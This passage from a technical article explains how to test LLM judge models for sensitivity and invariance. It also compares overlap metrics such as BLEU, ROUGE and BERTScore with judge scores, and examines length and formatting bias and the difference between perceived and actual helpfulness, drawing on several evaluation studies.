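An edit that should change the score for one quality may need to leave another score unchanged. For example, making an answer more formal should change its score for tone but not for correctness.

A judge's invariance and sensitivity can vary independently, because invariance is measured on harmless edits and sensitivity on meaningful ones. A judge that gives every answer a 3 has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict whenever any word changes has the reverse. Every combination in between is also possible. Good results on repeatability, answer order and prompt wording therefore don't show that a judge will notice a change in quality.

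Agreement with human ratings does not guarantee that separate scores measure separate qualities either. On a sample of HelpSteer2 answers, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a constant guess matched the human rating exactly 60% of the time. Their three judge models, scoring one criterion at a time, matched it 39% to 55% of the time.

Chen and colleagues tested overclaiming in scientific statements, which means claiming more than the evidence supports. Some of the meaningful edits widened a claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more certain, such as by deleting "may". The harmless edits changed formatting, formality or clause order. Three people who did not know which sentence in a pair had been edited checked whether the claim had changed. The researchers kept 246 of 288 meaningful edits and 96 of 190 harmless ones.

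A judge that reacts to the slightest difference will score higher on sensitivity and lower on invariance. To compare judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked each one for a graded score and chose a cut-off that kept its invariance at 0.90 or above.

| | Average over seven judges |
|---|---|
| Invariance (S) | 0.945 |
| Sensitivity (R), all meaningful edits | 0.319 |
| Sensitivity, wider claims | 0.383 |
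| Sensitivity, more certain claims | 0.262 |

The verdicts stayed the same after about 95% of harmless edits but changed after only 32% of meaningful ones. Sensitivity to meaningful edits ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so even the best of the seven models missed more than two in five.

These numbers do not apply directly to the qualities in HelpSteer. Overclaiming is a narrow and subtle quality, many of the edits changed only a word or two, and the judges were mostly small or inexpensive models. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.32 to overclaiming might catch nearly every plain factual error. But high consistency is not evidence that it would, and a developer can measure its sensitivity to those errors.

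### Damaging one quality at a time

The same idea works for a whole table of scores, and 50 answers are enough for a useful check.

1. Choose 50 answers to the project's own prompts that score well on every quality.
2. Write four altered versions of each. Make a central fact false in one, scramble the order of the sentences in another, add padding to a third, and make harmless changes of wording in the last.
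3. Ask two or three people, who don't know which version is which, to confirm that each edit changed only what it should.
4. Score all 250 texts with the judge prompt intended for the real comparison, and average the change in each score for each kind of edit.

The third step matters because it is hard to change only one quality. If an answer gives the same fact twice and the edit falsifies only one mention, the answer contradicts itself and becomes less coherent. Padding can also add claims, as when Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences and it inserted phrases such as "as is well known". In a first batch of 46 padded or elaborated sentences, people judged that 67% no longer made the same claims. Rewriting the instructions three times did not solve the problem, but a program that checked for a fixed list of such phrases brought the share down to 11%. Even then, the three people disagreed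 too often about these edits, so the researchers left the edits out of the test.

The results for an invented judge, scoring from 0 to 4, might look like this:

| Edit | Correctness | Coherence | Helpfulness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central fact made false | −1.9 | −0.8 | −1.7 | 0.0 |
| Sentences scrambled | −0.2 | −1.4 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Padding added | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| Harmless rewording | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

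The last row shows how much the scores move when nothing important has changed. Helpfulness is an overall rating, so it should fall along with correctness and coherence. The padded answers may also lose a little on correctness or coherence, depending on which score the rubric lowers for irrelevant material.

The fall of 0.8 in coherence after a false fact is suspicious because those answers read as clearly as before. The judge probably gave them lower coherence scores because it rated them less correct. With this judge, a variant that makes more factual errors would also appear to write less clearly.

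If the same edit lowered the correctness score by only 0.2, that would be a different problem. The score would barely respond to factual errors, so an unchanged correctness score for a new variant would be weak evidence that the variant had not introduced any.

Counting how many of the 50 scores fell is also useful, because a few large drops can make the average drop look large even if most scores didn't fall. With 50 edits, the share of scores that fell has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a judge that lowers its score after 90% of the damaging edits from one that does so after 30%, but not to distinguish 60% from 70%.

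If one score affects another, the developer can repeat the test with a separate call for each quality. Adding a false fact should then lower the coherence score less than before, while still lowering the correctness score by about as much. If the two scores still move together, it is safer to report them as one.

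## Why overlap metrics and judge models disagree

A judge model that reacts correctly to edits can still disagree with an overlap metric. The judge uses the question, which the metric does not use, and can also draw on anything it learned in training. Many disagreements result directly from how the metrics count matches.

### Counting shared words

BLEU dates from 2002 and was meant for machine translation. It is based on precision, the share of the answer's words and phrases that also occur in the reference:

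BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the precision for single words, p₂ for two-word phrases, and so on up to four words. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so an answer gains nothing by repeating "the". Precision alone would favour very short answers, since one correct word on its own has perfect precision. The brevity penalty, BP, corrects for this:

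BP = 1 if c > r

BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

An answer with 90% as many words as the reference loses about 11% of its score, and an answer with half as many loses 63%. Answers longer than the reference have no length penalty, but their precision usually falls as they add words that the reference lacks.

Because BLEU multiplies the four precisions, a single zero makes the whole score zero. One answer often shares no four-word phrase with its reference, so developers usually add up the counts over a whole test set before calculating the score. Even then, open-ended answers can score close to zero, as the original model's did in the medical study.

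ROUGE followed in 2004 as a metric for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts two-word phrases. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If m is the number of shared words, then

precision = m / c

recall = m / r

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (c + r)

Recall is the share of the reference that the answer recovers, and F1 balances recall against precision. Some published tables report ROUGE recall and others report F1. When answers get longer, recall can rise while F1 falls.

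### Comparing word vectors

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model turns each word (or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The metric then looks for the closest counterpart of each word in the other text:

recall = (1/r) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision = (1/c) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The xᵢ are the vectors of the reference, and the yⱼ are the vectors of the answer. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. BERTScore combines precision and recall into F1 the same way ROUGE does.

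This gives "medicine" some credit for matching "drug". But even unrelated words usually have a similarity well above zero, so weak answers still get fairly high scores. Some software rescales the scores to spread them out, which makes them easier to read but doesn't change which model comes first.

### One missing word

Suppose the reference is "The drug is not safe for children".

| Answer | Shared words | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
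|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug is safe for children" (wrong) | 6 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| "Drug is not safe for children" (right) | 6 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| "Children should avoid this medicine" (right) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

ROUGE-1 weights every word equally, so leaving out "not" lowers the score exactly as much as leaving out "the". The correct paraphrase scores 0.17 because "children" is the only word it shares with the reference.

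BLEU does no better. Neither the wrong answer nor the paraphrase contains a four-word phrase from the reference, so both score zero. If BLEU counted only phrases of one or two words, the wrong answer would score 0.76 and the paraphrase would still score zero.

BERTScore gives the paraphrase a higher score but has much the same problem with the missing "not". Suppose each word of the wrong answer has a similarity of 0.95 to its counterpart, and "not" has a similarity of 0.60 to its closest match (both figures are invented). Precision is then 0.95, recall is 0.90, and F1 is still about 0.92.

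Writing more references solves only half of the problem. If a second reference reads "Children should not take this medicine" and the metric uses whichever reference gives the higher score, the paraphrase's score rises from 0.17 to 0.73, but the wrong answer still scores 0.92.

A competent judge model should score this example correctly because it can recognize that "avoid" and "not safe" convey the same advice. Overlap and judge scores are therefore likely to disagree most when good answers can be worded in many ways, or when one word determines whether an answer is correct.

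### Longer answers

An answer's length can make overlap metrics and judge models disagree even when the answer contains no errors. Suppose a 40-word answer shares 30 words with a 40-word reference. The developer then changes the model's instructions, and the new answer has 120 words, 34 of them in the reference.

| | 40-word answer | 120-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 30 | 34 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.28 |
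| Recall | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

The longer answer contains more of the reference text, but its F1 is over 40% lower. A judge model may still score it higher, either because the extra 80 words are useful or because the model is biased towards long answers.

If a 120-word answer contains an entire 40-word reference word for word, its F1 is 2 × 40 / (120 + 40), or 0.50, and no answer of that length can score higher. The highest possible F1 depends only on the two lengths, so developers can calculate it before they interpret a low score.

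The same arithmetic can make a variant look better than it is. Chat models often write long answers, while the references in many datasets are short. If fine-tuning only teaches a model to be brief, F1 could rise from 0.43 to 0.75 while the answers lose a little content. BLEU can rise for the same reason, as long as the answers don't become shorter than the references. A developer can check for this by comparing average lengths and looking at precision and recall separately. If precision rose while recall stayed the same or fell, the variant is probably just writing less.

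### A narrow range of scores

Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026), in *Pass or Fail?*, used both BERTScore and a judge model to score four models on Greek exams. The questions came from entrance exams for selective state schools and from the national university entrance exams. The public sets contain 1,112 questions that need a written answer. The judge, Gemma 3 27B, compared each answer with the official or published solution and scored it 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 using a rubric for the subject. The table shows average scores as percentages.

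| Model | School exams, BERTScore | School exams, judge | University exams, BERTScore | University exams, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 45.5 | 65.7 | 30.8 |
| KriKri 8B | 68.3 | 69.9 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 69.4 | 83.5 | 66.9 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.3 | 84.2 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

All the BERTScore averages lie between 64% and 71%, while the judge model's averages range from 31% to 84%. Both methods still rank the models in the same order on the school exams. On the university exams, Qwen comes first according to the judge and last according to BERTScore.

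The first two rows compare Llama 3.1 8B with KriKri, a version of it further trained on Greek. On the university exams, KriKri's average score from the judge was nearly double Llama's, but its BERTScore was 0.9 points lower. The multiple-choice and true-or-false questions provide an independent check because they can be graded without a judge or BERTScore. On the university exams, KriKri answered 56.7% of them correctly and Llama 49.5%. This supports the judge's higher rating of KriKri, though the real improvement may be smaller than the gap in the judge's scores.

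The fall in BERTScore comes entirely from the Latin questions. On those 149 questions, KriKri's BERTScore was 7 points lower than Llama's, but its judge score was 19 points higher. Without Latin, KriKri's average BERTScore would have been slightly higher than Llama's, at 66.7 against 66.4. A developer who saw only the overall average would not know to look at the Latin answers.

A wrong answer can get a typical BERTScore. In one mathematics problem, two children have 27 sweets between them, one gives some to the other, and the task is to find how many each had at the start. The correct answer is 21 and 6, but Llama answered 15 and 12, which is what they had afterwards. Its BERTScore was about 0.70, close to Llama's average for mathematics, partly because the reference solution also includes 15 and 12 as intermediate results.

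The judge scored the answer 0, but wrongly claimed in its explanation that 15 and 12 met none of the problem's conditions. They add up to 27 and differ by three, as the problem requires of the final amounts. In another case, the judge gave 0.25 to a wrong answer about an ancient Greek pronoun because the answer showed some understanding of the passage. Kyriazi and colleagues report no human grades for these answers, and the judge comes from the same family as one of the models it graded. The judge's scores are probably more accurate than BERTScore's, but they can also be wrong.

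BERTScore also varied little in a test where it broadly agreed with judges. Hyeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *What Comes Next?*, introduced Omni-StoryBench, in which systems continue a children's book with a new page of text, an illustration and a line of speech. For the text, they compared BERTScore with the average score of three judge models, using 32 systems and 900 pages.

| | BERTScore (rescaled to 0–10) | Judges (1–10) |
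|---|---|---|
| Lowest system average | 8.02 | 3.30 |
| Highest system average | 9.08 | 9.39 |

The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.54, or 0.70 when comparing only the systems' rankings. The 32 systems used only 13 different underlying models, and systems that share a model tend to write similar text, so they provide less evidence than 32 independent systems would.

A metric with a narrow range can still be useful, but differences in its scores have to be judged against that range. On BERTScore's usual scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about a tenth of the distance between the best and worst story systems, but the same change would be trivial on the judges' scale. This comparison doesn't show whether readers would notice the change. The Greek and English scores aren't comparable because the level of BERTScore depends on the language and on the model that supplies the vectors.

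Length was probably one reason the story scores disagreed. The original pages averaged 107 characters, while large models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote more than 200. Judges rated the longer pages highly, but these models' BERTScores were only modestly better than those of weaker systems. Hyeon and colleagues argue that the added detail was often plausible but unsuited to a children's book.

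Human ratings mostly agreed with the judges' ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across systems. But the human raters applied the same four criteria as the judges (fit with the book's description, continuity, following the instructions, and consistency with the original page). None of these criteria covers whether the page is short enough for a child, so neither group had a clear reason to mark down the longer pages. Their agreement therefore doesn't show whether the longer pages were better.

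### Why agreement depends on the answers

The same metric can correlate strongly with a judge's scores on one set of questions and hardly at all on another. In *BenGER*, the benchmark of German legal reasoning, 12 systems answer questions from three collections, and GPT-5.4-mini judges the answers with access to the reference solution. The table gives the correlation between each metric and the judge's score for individual answers.

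| Collection | Answers | BLEU | ROUGE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam cases written for the benchmark | 180 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Published exam cases | about 6,960 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Short questions on legal principles | about 6,370 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

ROUGE accounts for nearly half of the variation in the judge's scores on the new exam cases (0.69 squared), but only 6% on the short questions.

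The form of the answers may explain much of this. In a German exam solution, the writer names a legal rule, defines its terms, applies them to the facts and states the result, so two good solutions to the same case will share many words. The short questions require a yes-or-no decision with reasons, and the most common error is the wrong decision. An answer with the wrong decision can still discuss the same principle in the same words as a correct one, as the wrong answer about the drug did.

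Word matching works best when the whole answer is fixed, such as a name or a date. A short explanation whose correctness depends on one word is among the hardest cases, so short answers are not always safe to score this way.

Averages can also hide the disagreement. On the published cases, BERTScore's correlation with the judge was only 0.37 for individual answers, but 0.97 for rankings of the 12 systems. Averaging over about 580 answers per system removes much of the noise, and the systems differed widely, with judge scores from 36 to 62 out of 100. The metrics and the judge still disagreed about systems in the middle of the ranking. A high correlation across such varied systems is weak evidence that BERTScore can distinguish a variant from its original.

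Some of the disagreement may also come from errors by the judge. On the 45 solutions that people also graded, the judge was harsher than the human graders on solutions with high overlap. Its mark minus the average human mark had a correlation of −0.54 with BLEU and −0.44 with ROUGE. The judge may have given too little credit to solutions close to the reference. Or it may have used a narrower range of marks than the human graders, which would produce the same pattern because the solutions with high overlap also tended to be the best.

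### The case for references

Overlap metrics still have practical advantages. BLEU and ROUGE need very little computation, even for thousands of answers. They return the same score for the same text as long as the software and its settings stay the same, so a developer can rerun last year's comparison exactly. They give a wrong answer no credit for a confident tone or neat formatting, but they do favour the reference's own wording, so style can still affect the score.

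The usual advice is to rely on overlap when answers are short and fixed. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested how well automatic matching works under those conditions. They collected answers from 36 open models on 15 English benchmarks and told the models to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. A program extracted this final answer and compared it with the reference. They also trained a small model to judge whether an answer was correct, given the question and the reference. The table shows how often each method was right.

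| Task | Matching rule | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Exact match | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | ROUGE-L | 73.0% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | Program that compares mathematical expressions | 87.3% | 93.9% |

ROUGE-L gave the wrong result for more than a quarter of the passage answers, often because the answers were wordy. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model's final answer is "It was Marie Curie who discovered it", they share two words, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (7 + 2), or 0.44. A program that accepts only answers above 0.5 would mark this correct answer wrong.

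Such errors distort comparisons because they affect some models more than others. On the passage questions, automatic matching understated the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B by 30.8 percentage points and that of Qwen3 0.6B by 13.8, although both models almost always followed the required format. A comparison between the two would therefore be off by 17 points. Comparisons with a variant that has learned to answer in full sentences could be distorted in the same way.

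The small model has 210 million parameters, far fewer than a typical judge, and takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor. It is an encoder, a type of model that reads text but doesn't write it. The researchers trained it on about a million answers that a larger model had labelled as correct or incorrect. Training on a tenth of that data took two hours on one graphics processor. The resulting model was about as accurate on multiple choice and mathematics but less accurate on the passage questions.

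Its accuracy figures need some caution because the larger model that labelled the training data also labelled the test data. Those labels matched people's on 97.5% of the 3,212 answers that people checked, but the small model may still have learned some of the larger model's tendencies. It beat Gemma 3 12B, a general model used as a judge, by 1.2 and 8.2 points on two passage benchmarks that were part of its training, but trailed it by 1.8 and 4.3 points on two that were not. The main tests covered only English questions with clearly right or wrong answers, so they don't show that the method would work for summaries or advice.

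Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tried using the small model only when the program couldn't find a final answer. On the passage questions, this raised accuracy only from 73.0% to 75.2%. Most of the errors came from comparing answers that the program had extracted successfully, so better extraction could not fix them.

A reference can also be useful for longer texts if the metric compares the parts that matter. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RWGBench*, evaluate the "related work" sections of scientific papers, which explain how a study relates to earlier research. They argue that a generated section can closely resemble the author's own while citing unsuitable papers or leaving out important ones. They therefore compare the lists of cited papers:

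citation precision = cited papers that the author also cited / all papers cited

citation recall = cited papers that the author also cited / all papers the author cited

These are the same formulas as for ROUGE-1, with papers in place of words. Since authors could often have cited a different paper on the same point, a softer version of recall gives partial credit for papers on a compatible topic. A developer could score the required facts in a medical answer or the legal provisions in an exam solution the same way. Someone must first decide which facts or provisions to list, but changes in wording then affect the score much less.

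### Reading a disagreement

When overlap and judge scores disagree about a variant, the direction in which each score changed can help identify the cause. The explanations below are only the most likely ones, and several can apply at once.

| Overlap | Judge | Likely explanation | Answers to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat or down | The variant has picked up the references' wording or length | Those with the largest rise in overlap, checking numbers, names and negations |
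| Down | Up | The variant rephrases more or writes more | Those that grew most, checking whether the additions are true and relevant |
| Flat | Up or down | A few decisive words changed, or the metric hardly responds to quality | Those with similar overlap but very different judge scores |
| Up | Up | A real improvement, or a change in length that suits both | A random sample |
| Down | Down | A real loss, or answers that are cut off or in the wrong format | The shortest answers and those with the lowest scores |

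The Latin results showed why it helps to break the averages down by question type before reading anything. The next step should be to check average length, precision and recall, which can reveal a simple change in length within minutes.

The developer can then calculate, for each prompt, how much the overlap score and the judge's score changed from the original model to the variant. The most informative prompts are those where one score rose sharply and the other fell. Reading 15 or 20 pairs of answers in each direction is usually manageable. The reader should not know which model wrote which answer, and should see the question before the reference. A reader who sees the reference first may start to favor answers that share its wording, as the overlap metric does.

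Prompts chosen this way help explain a disagreement, but they are extreme cases, so the developer can't use them to estimate how common a fault is. That requires a random sample that includes prompts where the two scores agree, because both can be wrong together, especially if the judge also sees the reference and the reference contains a mistake. Even if none of 20 randomly chosen answers has a serious fault, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as about 14%.

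## Whether longer answers score higher, and whether they deserve to

A change to a model often changes how much it writes, and a variant that writes more may win more comparisons for that reason alone. Longer answers usually contain more information, judges may prefer them, and they may serve the reader better, but these are three separate claims. A long answer can simply repeat itself, and a judge can reward detail that the reader doesn't need. Length bias means preferring longer answers more than their content justifies, so a judge's preference for long answers is not enough to show that the judge is biased.

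### What the extra words add

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

perceived quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers whether an answer is correct, consistent and free of abuse, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and usually grows with length. The researchers measure it as conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict for someone who has seen the prompt. A repeated sentence is easy to predict, so it adds almost no information mass.

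The formula is an assumption, which was tested by changing one part at a time. GPT-4 answered the same prompts in different styles, and a GPT-4 judge compared each version with GPT-4's ordinary answers.

- Pasting the ordinary answer three times in a row tripled its length but added no information, and the win rate fell below 50%.
- Lengthy answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost clearly, although they had about as much information mass as the ordinary ones.
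- Detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, and concise answers lost to them.

This judge rewarded extra material that seemed relevant, rather than length by itself. An instruction to be detailed, relevant and logical raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.2% on AlpacaEval, and to 66.5% on average across six sets of prompts. A developer can therefore raise a model's win rate substantially by changing the prompt, without making the model more capable. The answers may still have improved, since the instruction also asked for accuracy.

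Entropy is an imperfect measure of useful information because it does not distinguish true statements from false ones. An invented statistic is as hard to predict as a real one. It should lower an answer's desirability, but only if the judge notices it.

Hu and colleagues also give an example in which the question is whether a tweet that calls someone an idiot is offensive. The GPT-4 judge preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred one of about 190. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the extra information a judge rewards may be of no use to the person who asked.

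### Conflicting results from 2026

Norman and colleagues looked for length bias in ordinary answers by correlating each of 21 judges' verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers. On 2,391 MT-Bench pairs, the correlations ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103, where 0 means no relationship. They conclude that length bias is a much smaller practical concern than it was in 2023, but warn that they used only one rubric.

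In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had a model answer 50 questions and then write an expanded version of each answer. The expanded versions were meant to add elaboration but no new facts. They averaged 178 words, compared with 64 for the originals. An unbiased judge should usually call such a pair a tie.

In the table, length preference is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The last column gives the preference for markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) over the same content in plain prose, calculated the same way.

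| Judge | Length preference, simple prompt | Length preference, prompt with reasoning and rubric | Markdown preference, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, a measured length preference has a margin of error of up to 0.28. Under the simple prompt, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured longer answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably did. The results for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no preference. The attempt to expand an answer also failed in 16 of the 50 pairs, making it shorter. Soumik scored the verdicts by actual length, so in those pairs the original counted as the longer answer.

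The second prompt told judges to reason step by step and to score five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning. Four of the five judges then preferred longer answers more strongly. Most of these changes are too small to be sure of, but a rubric that rewards completeness could plausibly have this effect.

Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length. Under the simple prompt, every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude can therefore recognize when a longer answer contains more. The result is weaker evidence about the other three judges, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would have scored 100%.

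Chen and colleagues examined the labels that researchers use to validate judges. They trained simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. The table shows how often a predictor picked the answer labelled as better, where guessing would give 50%.

| Set of pairs | Source of the labels | Accuracy from surface features |
|---|---|---|
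| RM-Bench | How each pair was built | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | How each pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How each pair was built | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |

They also tested HelpSteer2, where people rated answers one at a time, and found that surface features hardly predicted the ratings.

RewardBench's designers tried to stop judges from succeeding by simply choosing the longer answer, but length still helps predict the favoured answer. Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer is correct on 59.7% of pairs.

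### How these results can all be true

The choice of judges cannot explain the conflict, because Norman and colleagues also tested all five judges that Soumik used. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest length preference in Soumik's test but a correlation of only 0.0011 in Norman and colleagues' test.

The answer pairs are a more likely explanation. Soumik's pairs had nearly the same content, so little except length could decide the verdict. Ordinary answers also differ in correctness, relevance and clarity, which can outweigh a preference for length. Chen and colleagues' findings concern the labels, so they are compatible with either result.

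A judge can be biased towards length even when its verdicts on ordinary pairs have a near-zero correlation with length. Suppose the longer answer is better in 40 of 100 pairs and worse in 60. An unbiased judge would choose the longer answer 40 times. A judge biased towards length might also choose it in 10 of the pairs where it is worse, for a total of 50. Its verdicts would then show no overall preference for length, even though all ten errors favoured the longer answer. Conversely, if longer answers are better in most pairs, even a perfect judge's verdicts will correlate with length.

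The correlations that Norman and colleagues report are also surprisingly small. Even if length and verdicts were unrelated, chance would typically produce values of up to about 0.02 in either direction with 2,391 pairs. All 21 values are below 0.011, and 17 are below 0.005. The results are not independent, because the judges saw the same pairs, but it is still odd that none is larger.

Comparing the judges with people raises the same doubt. Surface features predict 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, and the better judges agree with people on about 85% of pairs without ties. If a judge's errors were unrelated to surface features, its verdicts would match the surface predictor about 62% of the time (0.674 × 0.85 + 0.326 × 0.15). If the predictor relied heavily on length, the correlation should be well above 0.01. Either the predictor relies mostly on other features, such as formatting, or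 the correlation understates the effect of length.

A developer who calculates this correlation from comparisons run in both orders has to flip the sign of the length difference whenever the answers swap places. Otherwise the two orders cancel out, and the correlation is close to zero whatever length the judge prefers.

The padding test is better evidence of bias because it changes little except length. But real variants rarely differ only in padding, so a preference of +0.44 on padded pairs doesn't mean that length will determine the result of 44% of real comparisons. Results from one judge may also not apply to another, and the five judges Soumik tested are now old models. Developers can run the same test on the judge and prompt they use, with perhaps 200 pairs to reduce the margin of error to 0.14.

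Bias in the labels affects judges' scores on a benchmark. A judge that favours brevity has an advantage on RewardBench, regardless of how well it recognizes good answers. A judge's agreement with the labels is more convincing if it is well above what surface features alone can achieve.

### Formatting

In Soumik's test, markdown had a larger effect than length on four of the five judges, although both effects were close to zero for GPT-4o. The fifth judge, Llama, had similar preferences for both. Each pair appeared in both orders, so position bias cannot explain the preference for markdown.

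Some of this preference may be reasonable, since headings and lists can make technical instructions easier to follow. The judges' preference was stronger for technical topics than for creative writing. Claude chose markdown for every mathematics question but showed no overall preference on creative ones.

Soumik therefore had two people choose between the two formats on 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 60 choices, one of the two people was Soumik, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Still, people seem to care much less about formatting than most of these judges do.

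Long answers often contain more headings and lists, so a preference for formatting can look like a preference for length. To separate the two, a developer can remove the formatting from both models' answers and run the comparison again. If the model that scored higher loses its lead, the judge was probably rewarding its formatting. Tables and code should keep their structure, because removing it can make an answer harder to understand.

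### What people vote for

People can also favour length, although developers often treat human votes as the standard for judges. On MT-Bench, surface features predicted human votes better than they predicted the labels of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 or RM-Bench. People may like long or neatly formatted answers, or stronger models may tend to write in a recognizable style, in which case people could be voting for better content. Chen and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

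The human ratings in HelpSteer suggest that the effect of length on scores depends on the task and the instructions. Verbosity correlated only weakly with helpfulness in the first HelpSteer dataset and hardly at all in the second. Those raters followed written guidelines and scored each quality separately, whereas someone who picks a favourite answer is freer to reward detail.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed participants two responses to the same query, one of higher objective quality, and asked which they found more trustworthy. Many chose the worse response when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. Clarity and practical advice are useful, so these choices were not necessarily careless, but they did not reliably identify the better response.

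### Feeling helped and being helped

A helpfulness score normally measures perceived helpfulness, which is how useful an answer seems to its reader. Ratings and votes don't measure actual helpfulness, which is whether the answer lets the reader do something better, such as solve a problem or make a sound decision.

In one experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations. They showed 179 people 40 questions each, with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with only a statement of the model's confidence. The median long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one had 24 to 34.

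People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. That chance was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, where guessing would give 50%. The difference is too small to show that long explanations made people worse at telling them apart.

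The models' internal probabilities did much better, at 75% to 78%. The models thus had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations did not convey it. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time and were about as accurate as the model.

These were difficult questions for people without specialist knowledge, and the models are now old. An expert might use a longer explanation to find a mistake. More recent studies have nevertheless found a similar gap between how good an answer seems and how good it is:

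- In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people gave correct chatbot responses an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation.
- In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), researchers secretly replaced a helpful assistant with one that gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell to around 20% among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video, but their confidence hardly changed.

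Neither study tested length, so they support the general distinction but not the specific effect of longer explanations. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that length did not predict how much an assistant persuaded its users. But personalizing the answers added only 21 words, much less than the difference between the short and long explanations in the earlier experiment. The extra words also came with other changes to the answers, so the study could not isolate the effect of length.

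Text can also get high marks for quality without improving decisions. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested written explanations of a program's forecasts of household electricity use. Explanations from the same system had previously scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and plausibility. In five new experiments, judge models stood in for human readers, and the explanations did not improve their accuracy on any task. In one, the models estimated how far off a forecast was, and were right 41.7% of the time with the data alone and 39.2% with an added explanation. Because the readers were models, the experiments can't show how much the explanations would help a person.

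A small test with real readers can measure helpfulness more directly. For a model that answers questions about medicines, the developer could describe a patient to the readers and ask them whether that patient can safely take a particular drug. Half the readers would see the original model's answer and half the variant's. The developer would record whether each reader decided correctly, how long they took and how sure they were. If the variant's longer answers make readers more confident but no more accurate, readers will put more trust in their wrong decisions.

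### When detail earns its length

A longer answer most clearly deserves a higher score when the shorter one leaves out something necessary. Soumik's judges were right to prefer complete answers to ones that stopped partway.

Detail can also help when it makes an idea concrete. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) studied students' responses after an AI tutor tried to clear up their confusion. Students were more likely to show understanding when the tutor elaborated concretely, even after accounting for length. But each additional 100 words was associated with about 20% lower odds of understanding and 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. If half of the students would otherwise have understood, 20% lower odds would reduce that share to about 44%. The study did not assign lengths at random, and students with harder problems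 may have received longer explanations, so shorter ones would not necessarily have helped.

A brief statement of uncertainty can be more useful than a long explanation. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When the researchers analysed only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, perhaps because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the correct one.

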